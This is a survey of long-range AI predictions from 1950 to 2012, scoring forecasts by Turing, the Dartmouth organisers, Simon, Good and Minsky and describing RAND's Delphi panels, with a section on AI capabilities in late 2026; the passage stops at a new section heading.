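# The Track Record of Long-Range AI Predictions, 1950 to 2012

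## What counts as a long-range AI prediction, and how one is scored

Since 1950, scientists, philosophers, futurists and expert panels have made hundreds of predictions about artificial intelligence (AI), the effort to build machines that can do things that require intelligence in people. Many of these predictions concern human-level AI, a machine that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work a person can do. Others concern a single skill such as chess, tasks that no machine would ever do, or how intelligent machines would behave. A prediction's horizon is the number of years between when it is made and the date it names. A long-range prediction has a horizon of ten years or more. Many predictions made between 1950 and 2012 named dates that have now passed, so we can check whether they were right.

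Two early predictions each allowed ten years, but only one came true in time. In a 1957 talk, Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the first AI researchers, said that a computer would be the world's chess champion within ten years. IBM's Deep Blue beat the reigning champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, forty years after the talk. In 1961, Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, told a panel that engineers were almost certain to have much smaller components within a decade, shrinking transistor circuits about as much as the transistor had shrunk vacuum-tube computers. They did, and by 1971 Intel was selling a whole processor on one chip. Muehlhauser (2016) includes both remarks in a study of old AI forecasts, based on the original texts, for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. Simon and Shannon knew computers about as well as anyone alive, but Shannon was extending existing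 laboratory work, while nobody in 1957 knew how to build a chess champion.

The record includes talks and papers by individuals, surveys of experts, a database with 95 published dates for human-level AI, extrapolations of computing power, philosophical arguments, often without dates, and government programmes that spent money based on a forecast.

### Four types of prediction

In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) define a prediction broadly as anything that, if believed, narrows what one expects of the future. They sort AI predictions into four types.

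Timeline predictions put a date on an achievement. One example is Alan Turing's 1950 forecast that by 2000 a machine would do well at what people now call the Turing test. In this test, a judge has to tell from a typed conversation whether the other party is a person. Another example is a 2011 claim that AIs would be replacing scientists within a decade.

A scenario has the form "if this, then that". The economist Robin Hanson argued in 1994 that a human-level AI that was cheap to run and easy to copy would cause mass unemployment. Nobody can score this claim until someone builds a human-level AI, and it stays untested if that AI is expensive to run.

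Plans are conditional predictions that a given course of action will succeed if carried out. In 2008, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom set out a plan to scan a human brain and run a simulation of the scan on a computer. A failed attempt would count against the plan, though its defenders could always blame the execution.

The last type, which Armstrong and Sotala call "issues and metastatements", covers claims about the field itself, including claims that some approach cannot work. The physicist David Deutsch wrote in 2012 that no one would build an AI without a fundamentally new understanding of epistemology, the theory of knowledge. Steve Omohundro's 2008 argument that AIs of almost any design would show certain dangerous behaviours is also of this type.

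Timeline predictions dominate any count of hits and misses because they include a deadline, which makes them easier to score. Their dominance is little guide to which predictions mattered most. In a later paper, *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (2014), Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh kept the four types and treated every falsifiable statement about future AI as a prediction, dated or not.

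Before an undated prediction can be scored, someone has to identify the part that events could contradict. Some predictions, such as Ray Kurzweil's statement that a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029, need no such work. Others turn out to claim less than they seem to. Bruce Edmonds used a mathematical result to show that no intelligence can do better than average in every possible circumstance. As Armstrong and Sotala point out, this still allows for a program that beats every human in every situation a human will ever meet, so it rules out almost nothing.

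A scorer using this method can exaggerate an opponent's claim and weaken a friend's, and Armstrong and Sotala warn against doing so. They also accept that an author may reject the extracted version. If that happens, a failed prediction is at least as much evidence about the scorer's reading as about the author.

### What scoring needs

A prediction can be scored only if outsiders can check whether the event happened. Simon's prediction that a computer would become world chess champion is close to ideal, because the champion's identity is public knowledge. In the same talk he predicted that within ten years a computer would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value. He did not specify which critics or how many, so two fair-minded people could read the same concert reviews and disagree about whether the prediction came true.

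A prediction also needs a date. Simon also told that audience that "in a visible future" machines would handle problems as wide-ranging as those the human mind had taken on. As a statement about human-level AI, this is far more important than his chess prediction, but it set no deadline after which anyone could have declared it false.

Most early forecasters did not say how probable they thought their predictions were. Armstrong and Sotala summarise Turing's forecast as a 30% pass rate by 2000, where the 30% is how often the machine would fool the judge, not Turing's confidence that it would reach that rate. The mathematician I. J. Good came closer to giving a probability in 1965, when he called it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine, one far better than any human at every intellectual activity, within the twentieth century.

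Suppose Good meant a probability of 60%. The usual way to score such a statement is the Brier score, (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. No ultraintelligent machine appeared by 2000, so Good scores 0.36. A forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25, and a forecast of 5% would have scored 0.0025.

One event is weak evidence, though, because a 60% forecast should miss four times in ten. Many forecasts are needed to check calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. A forecaster who gives 60% to ten events and sees six of them occur is perfectly calibrated, but still averages 0.24, barely better than the 0.25 from always saying 50%. Nobody has that many cases for human-level AI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues,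 2026), a review from the research organisation RAND, still lists the lack of resolved forecasts (ones that events have already settled) among the field's main weaknesses.

Finally, a score means little without a baseline, a simple forecast to compare it with. For Simon's 1957 chess prediction, the natural baseline is that nothing changes and the champion in 1967 is still human, which turned out to be right where Simon was wrong. For Shannon's 1961 prediction about components, the baseline is that the existing trend continues. Shannon was correct, but his success looks less remarkable because he predicted more or less the same thing as the baseline.

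### Hindsight, selection and censoring

Even with all of that in hand, a scorer who works decades later can go wrong in ways the forecaster had no part in.

Hindsight bias is the tendency to see an outcome, once known, as having been foreseeable. Readers of Shannon's 1961 remarks are prone to it. He was discussing the wiring of a new kind of computer, for which he gave no date, and suggested that a machine for recognising patterns or translating languages might need a design in which no single component has a simple, describable job. A reader today is inclined to credit him with predicting neural networks, programs that learn by adjusting the strengths of many connections. Two years later, however, he wrote that he expected little in the way of spectacular results from simulated nerve nets "within the next decade or two", barring a breakthrough in neurophysiology. Muehlhauser acknowledges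 the same problem in his own work. He found a 1965 critique of AI by the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus impressive, but admitted that he could never know how it would have read to someone ignorant of the next fifty years.

Selection effects arise because only some predictions are written down and later collected for scoring. Muehlhauser notes that the great majority of early AI publications contain no forecast of how fast the field would move, and he thinks doubters may have had less reason to write their doubts down. About 70% of the 65 individual forecasts he examined came from three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a close circle of futurists from the 1990s, and the people one interviewer questioned in 2011 and 2012. The contractors who assembled the collection worked for an institute with ties to that futurist circle. He suggests they might have collected a rather different set if their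 contacts had been machine-learning researchers instead.

An invented example makes censoring easier to see. Suppose that in 1990 ten people each predict that human-level AI will exist by a certain year, with horizons of 5, 10, 15 and so on up to 50 years, so their dates run from 1995 to 2040. Suppose also that human-level AI arrives in 2022.

| Scored at the end of | Failed | Right | Still open |
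|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 2 | 0 | 8 |
| 2010 | 4 | 0 | 6 |
| 2020 | 6 | 0 | 4 |
| 2022 | 6 | 4 | 0 |

In 2000 every prediction that anyone can judge has failed. A critic could report a failure rate of 100%, and could add that failed forecasters favour short horizons, since the two failures average 7.5 years against 27.5 for the whole group. Both figures would be accurate and both would mislead, because only the short horizons have had time to fail. Twenty-two years later the same ten predictions yield four successes. (Even that depends on reading the dates as deadlines. If the person who said 2040 meant it as a best guess, the error is eighteen years.)

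This is close to the situation in 2012, when Armstrong and Sotala could count 15 failed timeline predictions and no successful ones, since nobody had built a human-level AI. By contrast, a claim that a machine will never do something can be proved wrong at any time but can never be confirmed.

### A short chronology

Historians usually date the founding of AI as a field to a workshop at Dartmouth College in the summer of 1956. Muehlhauser places the peak of AI hype from 1956 to 1973, a period when some leading researchers thought human-level AI might take only a couple of decades.

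Governments then cut funding. The American government stopped funding machine translation after a critical report in 1966, and in 1973 the Lighthill report led Britain to end support for AI research at all but two universities. Many histories call what followed the first AI winter, a period when funding and interest fell because AI had not met expectations. The dates of this period are unclear. Nils Nilsson, who worked in AI through those years, remembers roughly 1975 to 1985 as boom times. Danny Hillis found the MIT laboratory in "explosive growth" as a freshman in 1974. When he returned as a graduate student a few years later, he found that people there were learning that their demonstrations did not scale to larger problems.

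The AI boom of the early 1980s was driven by expert systems, programs that apply the rules of human specialists to one narrow task. One, R1, configured orders for the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation and by 1986 was saving it an estimated 40 million dollars a year. The AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988. Muehlhauser interprets this second wave of excitement as mostly about selling useful narrow programs, with human-level AI a lesser concern. Senior researchers warned of an "AI winter" at a 1984 panel, where the phrase originated, and the second slump came around the end of the decade.

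Starting in 2012, neural networks overtook other methods, first in image recognition and then in nearly every other area of AI. The language models of the 2020s are also neural networks.

### The state of AI in late 2026

Judging whether an old prediction was right requires knowing what machines can do now. Some abilities that forecasters once argued over are no longer in doubt. Computers can beat any human at chess, and they translate everyday text well enough for routine use.

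They can also work out an unfamiliar task without instructions. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small games whose rules and goals the player has to discover, and people can solve all of them. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results for a model released in September 2026. Astra scored 62.7% with a plain interface that carries forward only the notes the model saves, and 99.9% with one that also preserves its hidden reasoning between moves. With the second interface, it used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. The lower score is better for comparing models from different companies. ARC Prize stresses that the games are tidy environments with fixed rules.

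Mathematics has moved faster still. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found it with the company's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check each logical step. According to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it a day later. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Alpöge steered the search for about six weeks, and he admits that he does not yet understand every argument in the proof. The result shows that machines can now contribute to mathematics at the highest level, but leaves open whether they can do so without human steering.

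The gaps are plainest in the physical world. When Elon Musk announced on 22 November that superintelligence had arrived, the AI researcher Yann LeCun replied that no car yet drives itself in all conditions, a skill most 17-year-olds learn in about 20 hours of practice. He added that robots cannot match an untrained eight-year-old. El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026) reports the exchange. Office work falls somewhere in between. OpenAI advertises its Astra model as the world's best at using computers, but in the company's own tests it scored 72.6% on a computer-use benchmark and 41.4% on an automation benchmark.

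Those two figures come secondhand from AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), which covers the largest dispute, whether human-level AI (often called "AGI", for artificial general intelligence) already exists. In September Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker NVIDIA, said it had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that for him "we're there". Neither gave a definition or a test, and AGI Society finds no test that researchers generally accept. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and declines to say that Astra has it. In November One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* used a looser standard, an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks one can do on a computer, but still judged that Anthropic's newest model only "almost" met it.

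The choice of definition can move a date by decades. Sarma and colleagues cite a survey of AI researchers whose median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, while the median for full automation of labour was 2116. (Language models drafted most of the RAND text and people checked it, but these figures come from a published survey.)

The dispute affects only a small part of the old record. Huang and Brockman were talking about a model from September 2026, so their claims don't change the result for forecasts of human-level AI for 1978 or 2000, which failed on any definition. The dispute matters for forecasts that named a year from the mid-2020s onward, and "disputed" is the right mark for those for now.

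## Predictions by the founders of the field, 1950 to 1973

The best-known AI predictions come from a handful of people in the field's first two decades. Later writers usually quote one line from each prediction, but the surrounding text sometimes changes the line's meaning.

### Turing's forecast for 2000

Alan Turing, who had worked out the theory of general-purpose computers in the 1930s, described his imitation game in a 1950 paper. A judge exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman, and the man tries to pass for the woman. Turing then put a machine in the man's place and asked whether the judge would guess wrong as often. He wanted this question to replace the vaguer question of whether machines can think.

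Later in his 1950 paper, Turing made a dated forecast. He believed that in about fifty years people would be able to program computers with a storage capacity of about a billion to play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of making the right identification after five minutes of questioning. *Turing's Test, a Beautiful Thought Experiment* (2024) quotes the forecast alongside Turing's other versions of the question.

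Turing's fifty-year forecast of computer hardware was excellent. He counted storage in binary digits, so the billion he predicted comes to about 125 megabytes. That is more than ten thousand times the memory of the IBM 701, which IBM announced two years after his paper and which had 73,728 bits. According to *Variations of the Turing Test in the Age of Internet* (2009), PCs with 128 megabytes of main memory became common around the end of the millennium.

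Programs took longer than Turing predicted to fool at least 30% of judges in the imitation game. In 1999, a year before his deadline, *What Next?*, a list of research goals for computing, still described computers as tools and collaborators rather than intelligent machines. By 2009, the best result in the Loebner Prize, a contest for programs that try to pass as human, was that of Elbot, which had fooled 3 of 12 judges, one short of Turing's threshold. In 2014, a chatbot that posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy fooled 10 of 30 judges at an event in London, and the organisers announced that a machine had passed. Many researchers objected that the persona excused both bad English and ignorance.

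The closest match to Turing's conditions is a pair of experiments from 2025, which Jones and Bergen published in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026). Each judge chatted for five minutes with two witnesses at once, one human and one machine, then said which was human. The participants were 126 psychology students and 158 paid online workers recruited through Prolific. Some of the language models were given only some background information and an instruction to convince the judge that they were human. Others were also told to act like an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. As a check, Jones and Bergen included ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s.

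The table shows how often judges picked the right witness over 1,023 games. Anything up to 70% meets Turing's figure.

| Machine witness | Judges right (students) | Judges right (online workers) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 31% | 24% |
| Llama 3.1 with persona | 55% | 35% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 72% | 58% |
| Llama 3.1 without persona | 74% | 53% |
| ELIZA | 82% | 73% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 83% | 75% |

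When prompted to adopt a persona, both models easily beat Turing's figure, and judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human more often than they picked the actual human. Without a persona, the models met the figure with online workers and narrowly missed it with students. Turing said only that it would be "possible to programme" such a machine, so it seems fair to grade his prediction on the results from the best prompt.

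Turing's figure is also a low threshold. ELIZA, which nobody considers intelligent, came within three percentage points of it among the online workers. *Who are you?* (2026) points out that the five minutes and the 70% come from a separate prediction about machines around 2000, not from Turing's criterion for the game. Jones and Bergen use a stricter standard, in which judges must do no better than chance. By their count, three systems have met it, counting results from a later run with a 15-minute limit.

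One could date the success two years earlier. In a mass online game with two-minute chats, players facing a bot were right only 60% of the time, and Jones and Bergen reported in *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023) that GPT-4 with its best prompt passed in 49.7% of games. But in both cases the judge talked to a single partner and had to decide whether it was human, which is easier for the machine than the three-party game, where the judge compares it directly with a person. When other researchers tried older language models in the three-party game, judges identified the machine more than 90% of the time.

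Newer experiments support the result. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, ran the game in Finnish with ChatGPT 5.2 and no time limit, expecting the model to do worse than in English. Judges were right in 17 of 36 games. They were often misled by colloquial Finnish, which they took as a sign of a person. The sample is small, but it makes a true rate of correct identification above 70% unlikely.

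*Inverse Turing Bench* (Hager, Rathi and colleagues, 2026) tested a range of automatic judges on transcripts from Jones and Bergen's games. The best, a commercial detector, was right 89% of the time, compared with 55% for the human judges, so the machines' text still differs measurably from people's. Turing wanted a judge "who should not be expert about machines" (quoted in *Passed the Turing Test*, 2024), so the detector's success doesn't count against his prediction.

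If the date of success is 2025, Turing's game took 75 years instead of the 50 he predicted, so his date was 25 years too early and his timescale was off by a factor of 1.5. He meant his storage figure both as a forecast of what computers would have in 2000 and as an estimate of what the game would require. The forecast was right, but nobody has shown that this much storage is enough to play the game. The Llama model in the table has 405 billion adjustable numbers, which even at four bits each would fill about 1,600 times the storage he allowed.

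### The Dartmouth proposal

In 1955 John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon proposed a two-month study of artificial intelligence by ten people at Dartmouth College the following summer. They conjectured that people could, in principle, describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. The group would try to make machines use language, form abstractions and concepts, solve problems that only humans could then solve, and improve themselves. The organisers thought a well-chosen group could make "a significant advance" on one or more of these problems in a summer.

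Armstrong and colleagues treat the proposal as a plan that rested mainly on expert judgement, and they argue that an impartial reader in 1955 should have taken it seriously. The four researchers who wrote it had as strong a claim as anyone to expertise in a machine that did not yet exist. Rochester had designed the IBM 701, and Minsky had worked extensively with neural networks. The proposal was also well thought out. The four broke the problem into parts, knew that a machine could not simply search through every possibility, and discussed how to build reliable machines from unreliable components.

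They also had a record of taking complicated problems, making simple models of them and improving the models until they worked. Armstrong and colleagues suspect that the organisers' confidence came from assuming that intelligence was another problem of this kind. Computers were already doing calculations that had once required highly skilled people, so there was no obvious reason to think that parsing an English sentence would be harder. (It was, and later researchers named the pattern Moravec's paradox.)

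A critic in 1955 could still have doubted the proposal, since philosophers had spent centuries pointing out how subtle the mind is, and the early successes of formal models might have been the easy ones. Expecting intelligence from a machine with 73,728 bits of memory also meant assuming that most of what the brain does is unnecessary. Armstrong and colleagues say this assumption was neither obviously wrong nor obviously right at the time, and that the proposal needed only more humility about which parts might prove hard.

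Armstrong and colleagues nevertheless judge the predictions very wrong. All the tasks were much harder than the organisers claimed, and none was complete by 2014. Armstrong and colleagues trace the error to the use of ordinary words such as "concept" and "abstraction". The organisers understood these words informally and could capture a little of that understanding in a formal model, so they assumed they could capture the rest.

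This verdict fits the proposal's ambitions better than its literal promise. Almost any decent result could count as "a significant advance" on "one or more" problems, and no outsider could have checked the claim in September 1956. But McCarthy himself thought the summer had fallen short, and said at a conference in 2006 that the main reason was that AI was harder than the organisers had thought. The verdict on the tasks is also out of date, since about seventy years after the proposal, the language models that fool judges in the imitation game clearly use language.

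### Simon and Newell's four predictions

Herbert Simon made four predictions for the next ten years in a 1957 talk, which he and his collaborator Allen Newell published in 1958. He predicted that a computer would be the world's chess champion, unless the rules barred it from competing, and that a computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem. He also predicted that a computer would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value, and that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or of qualitative statements about their characteristics.

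None of the four had come true by the end of 1967.

Chess is the easiest to measure. Simon allowed ten years. The best-known program of 1967, MIT's Mac Hack, was entering human tournaments and playing like an ordinary club player. Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, so the achievement took 40 years, which is 30 years late and four times as long as Simon had allowed. (Strictly, Deep Blue won a six-game match against the champion and never held the title, but it would be petty to mark Simon down for that.)

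The forecast of a chess champion by 1967 mattered to early researchers because many of them expected general intelligence to follow soon after. Muehlhauser quotes a 1983 history by Edward Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck, according to which the young AI scientists of the 1950s and 60s believed that understanding great chess playing would mean reaching the core of human intellectual behaviour. But Deep Blue won by examining around 200 million positions a second on special-purpose chips, and it could only play chess. Chess turned out not to need general intelligence, so even a correct date for a chess champion would have been a poor guide to when human-level AI would arrive.

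When Simon's theorem prediction came true depends on what counts as an important theorem and what counts as discovering one. In 1996 a program at Argonne National Laboratory proved the Robbins conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open since the 1930s. The program found the proof by itself, but a person had posed the problem, and few mathematicians would rank it among the major theorems. The prediction came true 29 years late if this proof counts, and later under a stricter standard.

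The music prediction is even harder to grade. In 1997 listeners at the University of Oregon heard three pieces in the style of Bach, and most thought the one by David Cope's composing program was the real Bach. That was forty years after Simon's talk, the same interval as for chess. But Simon predicted that critics would admire a program's music, and the listeners' mistake does not establish that.

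Simon and Newell were partly right about the direction of psychology. From the 1960s onward, many psychologists described the mind as processing information, in terms borrowed from computing. But most psychological theories did not take the form of programs by 1967, and they still don't. The prediction also allowed for qualitative statements about programs, which is so loose a condition that someone determined to defend the prediction could count a good deal of modern psychology.

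### Simon on "any work that a man can do"

In 1960 Simon wrote that machines would be capable, within twenty years, "of doing any work that a man can do". Many writers have quoted this as a forecast of human-level AI by 1980, and some, who take it from a 1965 reprint, give the date as 1985. The sentence comes from a discussion of which jobs people would hold in 1980, in which Simon concluded that most people would still be employed.

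Simon reasoned from comparative advantage, the principle that each worker should do what they are relatively best at, even if someone else is better at everything. Suppose a machine can process 100 forms or dig 2 ditches in an hour, while a person can process 10 forms or dig 1 ditch. The machine is better at both, but it gives up 50 forms for each ditch it digs, while the person gives up only 10. It therefore makes sense for the machine to do the paperwork and the person to dig.

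Applying this to 1980, Simon expected people to keep jobs in rough, unpredictable surroundings, such as driving earth-moving equipment, along with some kinds of open-ended problem solving and services where face-to-face contact matters. People would be "somewhat less involved" in an organisation's daily work and somewhat more involved in maintaining the system that does it. This prediction is much milder than the famous sentence suggests, and Muehlhauser concludes that it isn't so clear Simon was talking about human-level AI.

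However, the passage only partly excuses Simon. The ditch example shows that people can keep a comparative advantage even when machines can do everything, so the second half of his argument does not weaken the first. He began his prediction with the word "technologically", and as a technological claim it failed. No machine in 1980 could do every kind of work that a person could do, and none can today. The passage was fairly good as a forecast of what people would be doing in 1980, especially about the earth-moving equipment.

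### Good's moving dates

I. J. Good had worked with Turing on codebreaking during the war. He made four forecasts in eleven years, so he is the best example from this period of how one person revised his predictions.

| Year | What Good forecast | Date | Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1959 | "A really useful artificial brain" | about 1979 (1972 to 1989) | 20 years (13 to 30) |
| 1962 | A machine that sets off an explosion in science | 1978 | 16 years |
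| 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine, "more probable than not" | by 2000 | up to 35 years |
| 1970 | An ultraintelligent machine | about 1994 (1984 to 2004) | 24 years (14 to 34) |

The ranges for 1959 come from Good's own formula, 20 years "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2". This is a sensible way to express uncertainty about a delay, because a project is more likely to finish ten years late than ten years early. Quotations tend to omit his condition that the 20 years applied only if someone built the machine within the next hundred years, or by 2059. He considered that "odds on", meaning more likely than not, but allowed that it might never happen.

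In 1962 he thought the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Many times that expense would probably buy the intelligence of a baby, and a further small percentage would buy a baby Newton. He estimated the cost at $10^(8.7 ± 1), or about $500 million, with a range from $50 million to $5 billion.

Between 1959 and 1970, Good's central estimate moved fifteen years later, from 1979 to 1994. The comparison is rough, since an ultraintelligent machine is a more demanding goal than a useful artificial brain. The 1965 forecast is a deadline rather than a best guess, so it does not conflict with the later estimate of 1994. Good was right to move his estimate later but did not move it far enough, since even 2004, the latest date in his 1970 range, passed without anything like the machine he described.

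### Minsky and the *Life* interview

Marvin Minsky, one of the Dartmouth organisers, definitely made two general forecasts. In 1961, when he was 33, he said he was very optimistic and that "within our lifetime machines may surpass us in general intelligence". No machine had done so when Minsky died in January 2016, but this doesn't make the forecast wrong, because he said only that it "may" happen.

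In 1967, Marvin Minsky was convinced that within a generation few areas of intellect would remain beyond machines, and that people would have "substantially solved" the problem of creating artificial intelligence. If a generation is 25 to 30 years, the deadline fell between 1992 and 1997, and the prediction failed. In 1997 the best chess program could beat Kasparov, but no program could hold a conversation or reliably recognise ordinary objects in a photograph.

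The most often quoted prediction appeared in November 1970, in a *Life* magazine article by Brad Darrach about Shakey, a wheeled robot at the Stanford Research Institute. According to Darrach, Minsky told him "with quiet certitude" that a machine with "the general intelligence of an average human being" would exist in three to eight years (1973 to 1978). The machine would be able to read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics, tell a joke and have a fight, and it would reach genius level a few months later.

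Minsky denied having said it. Pamela McCorduck and Daniel Crevier both report in their histories of the field that he protested in writing when the article appeared, and he called the quotation "made up" in an interview published in 1997. Muehlhauser found good reasons to distrust Darrach in general. Bert Raphael, who had spent a lot of time with Darrach for the article, told McCorduck that Darrach described watching the robot Shakey hurry from office to office, although the team had never demonstrated anything for him. Raphael also said that many of the direct quotes were imaginary or completely out of context. Darrach wrote that Shakey could travel about the moon for months without instructions from Earth, but Crevier says it could barely navigate straight corridors. Darrach also misspelled the robot's name throughout and called Alan Turing "Ronald".

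Darrach, however, claimed to have checked the forecast with other AI researchers, many of whom thought it somewhat wishful and commonly said "give us 15 years". If he reported them accurately, the quotation was only an extreme version of what people in the field were saying. But this evidence comes from the same reporter as the quotation. The roboticist Hans Moravec provided better evidence in 1988, when he recalled that full machine intelligence within ten years had seemed a plausible aim when McCarthy set up his AI group at Stanford in 1963.

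Minsky's later account of his own views is also doubtful. He recalled that around 1970 he had agreed with McCarthy's estimate of "four to four hundred years", but Muehlhauser could not find McCarthy saying anything like that before 1977, or Minsky endorsing it before 1981. By then the failure of the early optimism was well known. Muehlhauser also could not find a copy of Minsky's original rebuttal, which might show what Minsky objected to.

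On balance, the *Life* quotation does not belong in Minsky's record. The only witness to it was unreliable, and Minsky denied it immediately, years before the prediction could have failed. It also fits badly with the forecast he had published three years earlier, in 1967, which pointed to the 1990s. That forecast is enough to show that he was too optimistic, without the *Life* article.

The table below lists the predictions and their errors. Where the predicted event has not clearly happened, errors are counted up to 2026 and given as "at least" that many years. For forecasts of human-level AI or beyond, that minimum is correct even if such a machine arrived this year, as some believe.

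| Prediction | Date named | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turing 1950, storage of a billion bits | about 2000 | Common in PCs by about 2000 | None |
| Turing 1950, imitation game | about 2000 | 2025 in the three-party game | 25 years |
| Dartmouth 1955, a significant advance in one summer | 1956 | Too vague to score; the tasks took decades | None calculable |
| Simon and Newell 1957, chess champion | 1967 | 1997 | 30 years |
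| Simon and Newell 1957, important new theorem | 1967 | 1996 at the earliest | At least 29 years |
| Simon and Newell 1957, admired music | 1967 | No agreed test; perhaps 1997 | Perhaps 30 years |
| Simon and Newell 1957, psychology as programs | 1967 | Has not happened | At least 59 years |
| Simon 1960, any work a man can do | 1980 | Has not happened | At least 46 years |
| Good 1959, useful artificial brain | about 1979 | Failed, even at the end of his range | At least 47 years |
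| Good 1962, explosion in science | 1978 | Failed | At least 48 years |
| Good 1965, ultraintelligent machine | by 2000 | Failed | At least 26 years |
| Good 1970, ultraintelligent machine | about 1994 | Failed, even at the end of his range | At least 32 years |
| Minsky 1961, machines "may" surpass us | his lifetime (to 2016) | Did not happen | None, because of "may" |
| Minsky 1967, AI substantially solved | about 1992 to 1997 | Failed | At least 29 years |
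| *Life* 1970, average human intelligence | 1973 to 1978 | Failed; Minsky denied saying it | At least 48 years |

Every error in the table is in the same direction. The one clear success is a forecast of computer memory.

### How widespread the optimism was

Not everyone in the field expected thinking machines by about 1980. Muehlhauser found that some of the earliest researchers were optimistic, but that later writers commonly exaggerate their optimism, as they have with Simon's sentence about work and the *Life* quotation.

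Other well-informed people were more careful. In a widely read 1960 paper, the psychologist and computer scientist J. C. R. Licklider expected people and computers to work in close partnership before machines could do much thinking alone. He cited an Air Force study group's estimate that machines would not do much militarily significant thinking by themselves before 1980. He allowed five years to develop the partnership, which left 15 years to use it, but he added that the 15 "may be 10 or 500". Shannon had signed the Dartmouth proposal, but in 1963 he wrote that machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future", if they ever came.

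The optimists did not always persuade their audience. At a 1961 panel, McCarthy told John Pierce, the head of research at Bell Labs, that his general picture of computing was "almost completely false". Pierce, who had admitted that he was no expert on computers, replied that he was not at all converted. Minsky then offered to bet that an IBM 704, a machine from the mid-1950s, could eventually read handwriting faster than a person if someone programmed it properly. Pierce answered, "These are nice bets, but how long do we have to wait?"

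Muehlhauser asked himself which side he would have taken. If he had studied the question for fewer than 15 hours, mostly by talking to people like Simon and Minsky, he thinks he might well have believed them. If he had spent more than 40 hours and seriously attempted a forecast, he thinks he would probably have ended up closer to Shannon and Pierce, especially after 1965, when he could have read Hubert Dreyfus's critique of the field. This is a guess made in hindsight, but it suggests that people who looked for grounds for doubt at the time could have found them.

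Most researchers of the period published no date for human-level machines. Only five of the 65 individual forecasts that Muehlhauser examined come from the earliest AI scientists before 1971. In a 1972 survey of 67 computer scientists, the largest group, 42%, answered that human-level machines were more than fifty years away.

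## Expert panels and surveys, 1964 to 2012

Panels and surveys can reduce the selection effects in published predictions because they also reach experts who would not otherwise have shared their guesses. In 1963 and 1964, RAND ran one of the earliest panels to put dates on AI. The panel worked in writing, using a technique called Delphi that RAND researchers had devised in the late 1940s.

### How a Delphi study works

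In a Delphi study, experts answer questionnaires anonymously over several rounds and see a summary of the group's answers between rounds. The aim is to get the benefits of a discussion without the social pressure to defer to the best speaker or the most famous person, or to defend in public an opinion one no longer holds.

*Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (Gordon and Helmer, 1964) describes six panels, on scientific breakthroughs, population, automation, space, the prevention of war, and weapons. Each panel received four questionnaires, about two months apart. Gordon and Helmer approached about 150 people, and 82 answered at least one. More than half of the 82 were RAND staff or consultants. The outsiders included the novelists Isaac Asimov and Arthur C. Clarke, and Warren Weaver, the mathematician whose 1949 memorandum had started research on machine translation.

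One question put to the automation panel went through the rounds like this:

1. In the first round, panellists suggested developments they thought possible within 50 years. One suggestion was that computing machines would become the most significant intelligence on earth.
2. In the second round, each panellist divided 100 points of probability among a series of periods, the last of which was "later than 2013". Gordon and Helmer used the answers to work out the year by which each person gave the event an even chance. They then took the median (the middle answer) and the quartiles, the two dates that enclose the middle half of the answers. The upper quartile was "never", so at least a quarter of the panel thought the event would never become likely.
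3. Gordon and Helmer suspected that people were reading the question in different ways, so they replaced it. They now asked when there would be a machine that comprehends standard IQ tests and scores above 150. The median was 1995, and the middle half of the answers ran from 1985 to 2025.
4. In the last round they explained that "comprehends" meant only that the machine could respond to questions printed in English, perhaps with diagrams. They also passed on the reasons of people who disagreed with the majority. Some had argued that it would take less than 20 years, because researchers would have solved general pattern recognition by then. The median moved to 1990, and the middle half narrowed to between 1984 and 2000.

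Gordon and Helmer offered this as an example of the benefits of better wording. The new question is easier to score, but it is a different question, since a machine could do very well on IQ tests without being the most significant intelligence on earth. The science panel considered a version close to the original wording and agreed that the event would not happen for decades, if ever. That forecast has held up much better than the one about IQ tests.

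Across the panels, when the median date for an event was x years away, the middle half of the answers ran on average from about 2x/3 to 5x/3 years away. Counting from 1964, an event with a median date of 2000 would have quartiles of about 1988 and 2024. This range is proportionally almost the same as I. J. Good's 20 years "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2". It measures how much the panellists disagreed about the even-odds date, and does not imply a 50% chance that the event would fall inside it.

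Some panels also gave the year by which they were 90% confident an event would have happened. These years were typically 1.8 times as far away as the even-odds years. For a forecast made in 1964 with even odds by 1990, the 90% year would be about 2011.

### The RAND panels' dates for AI

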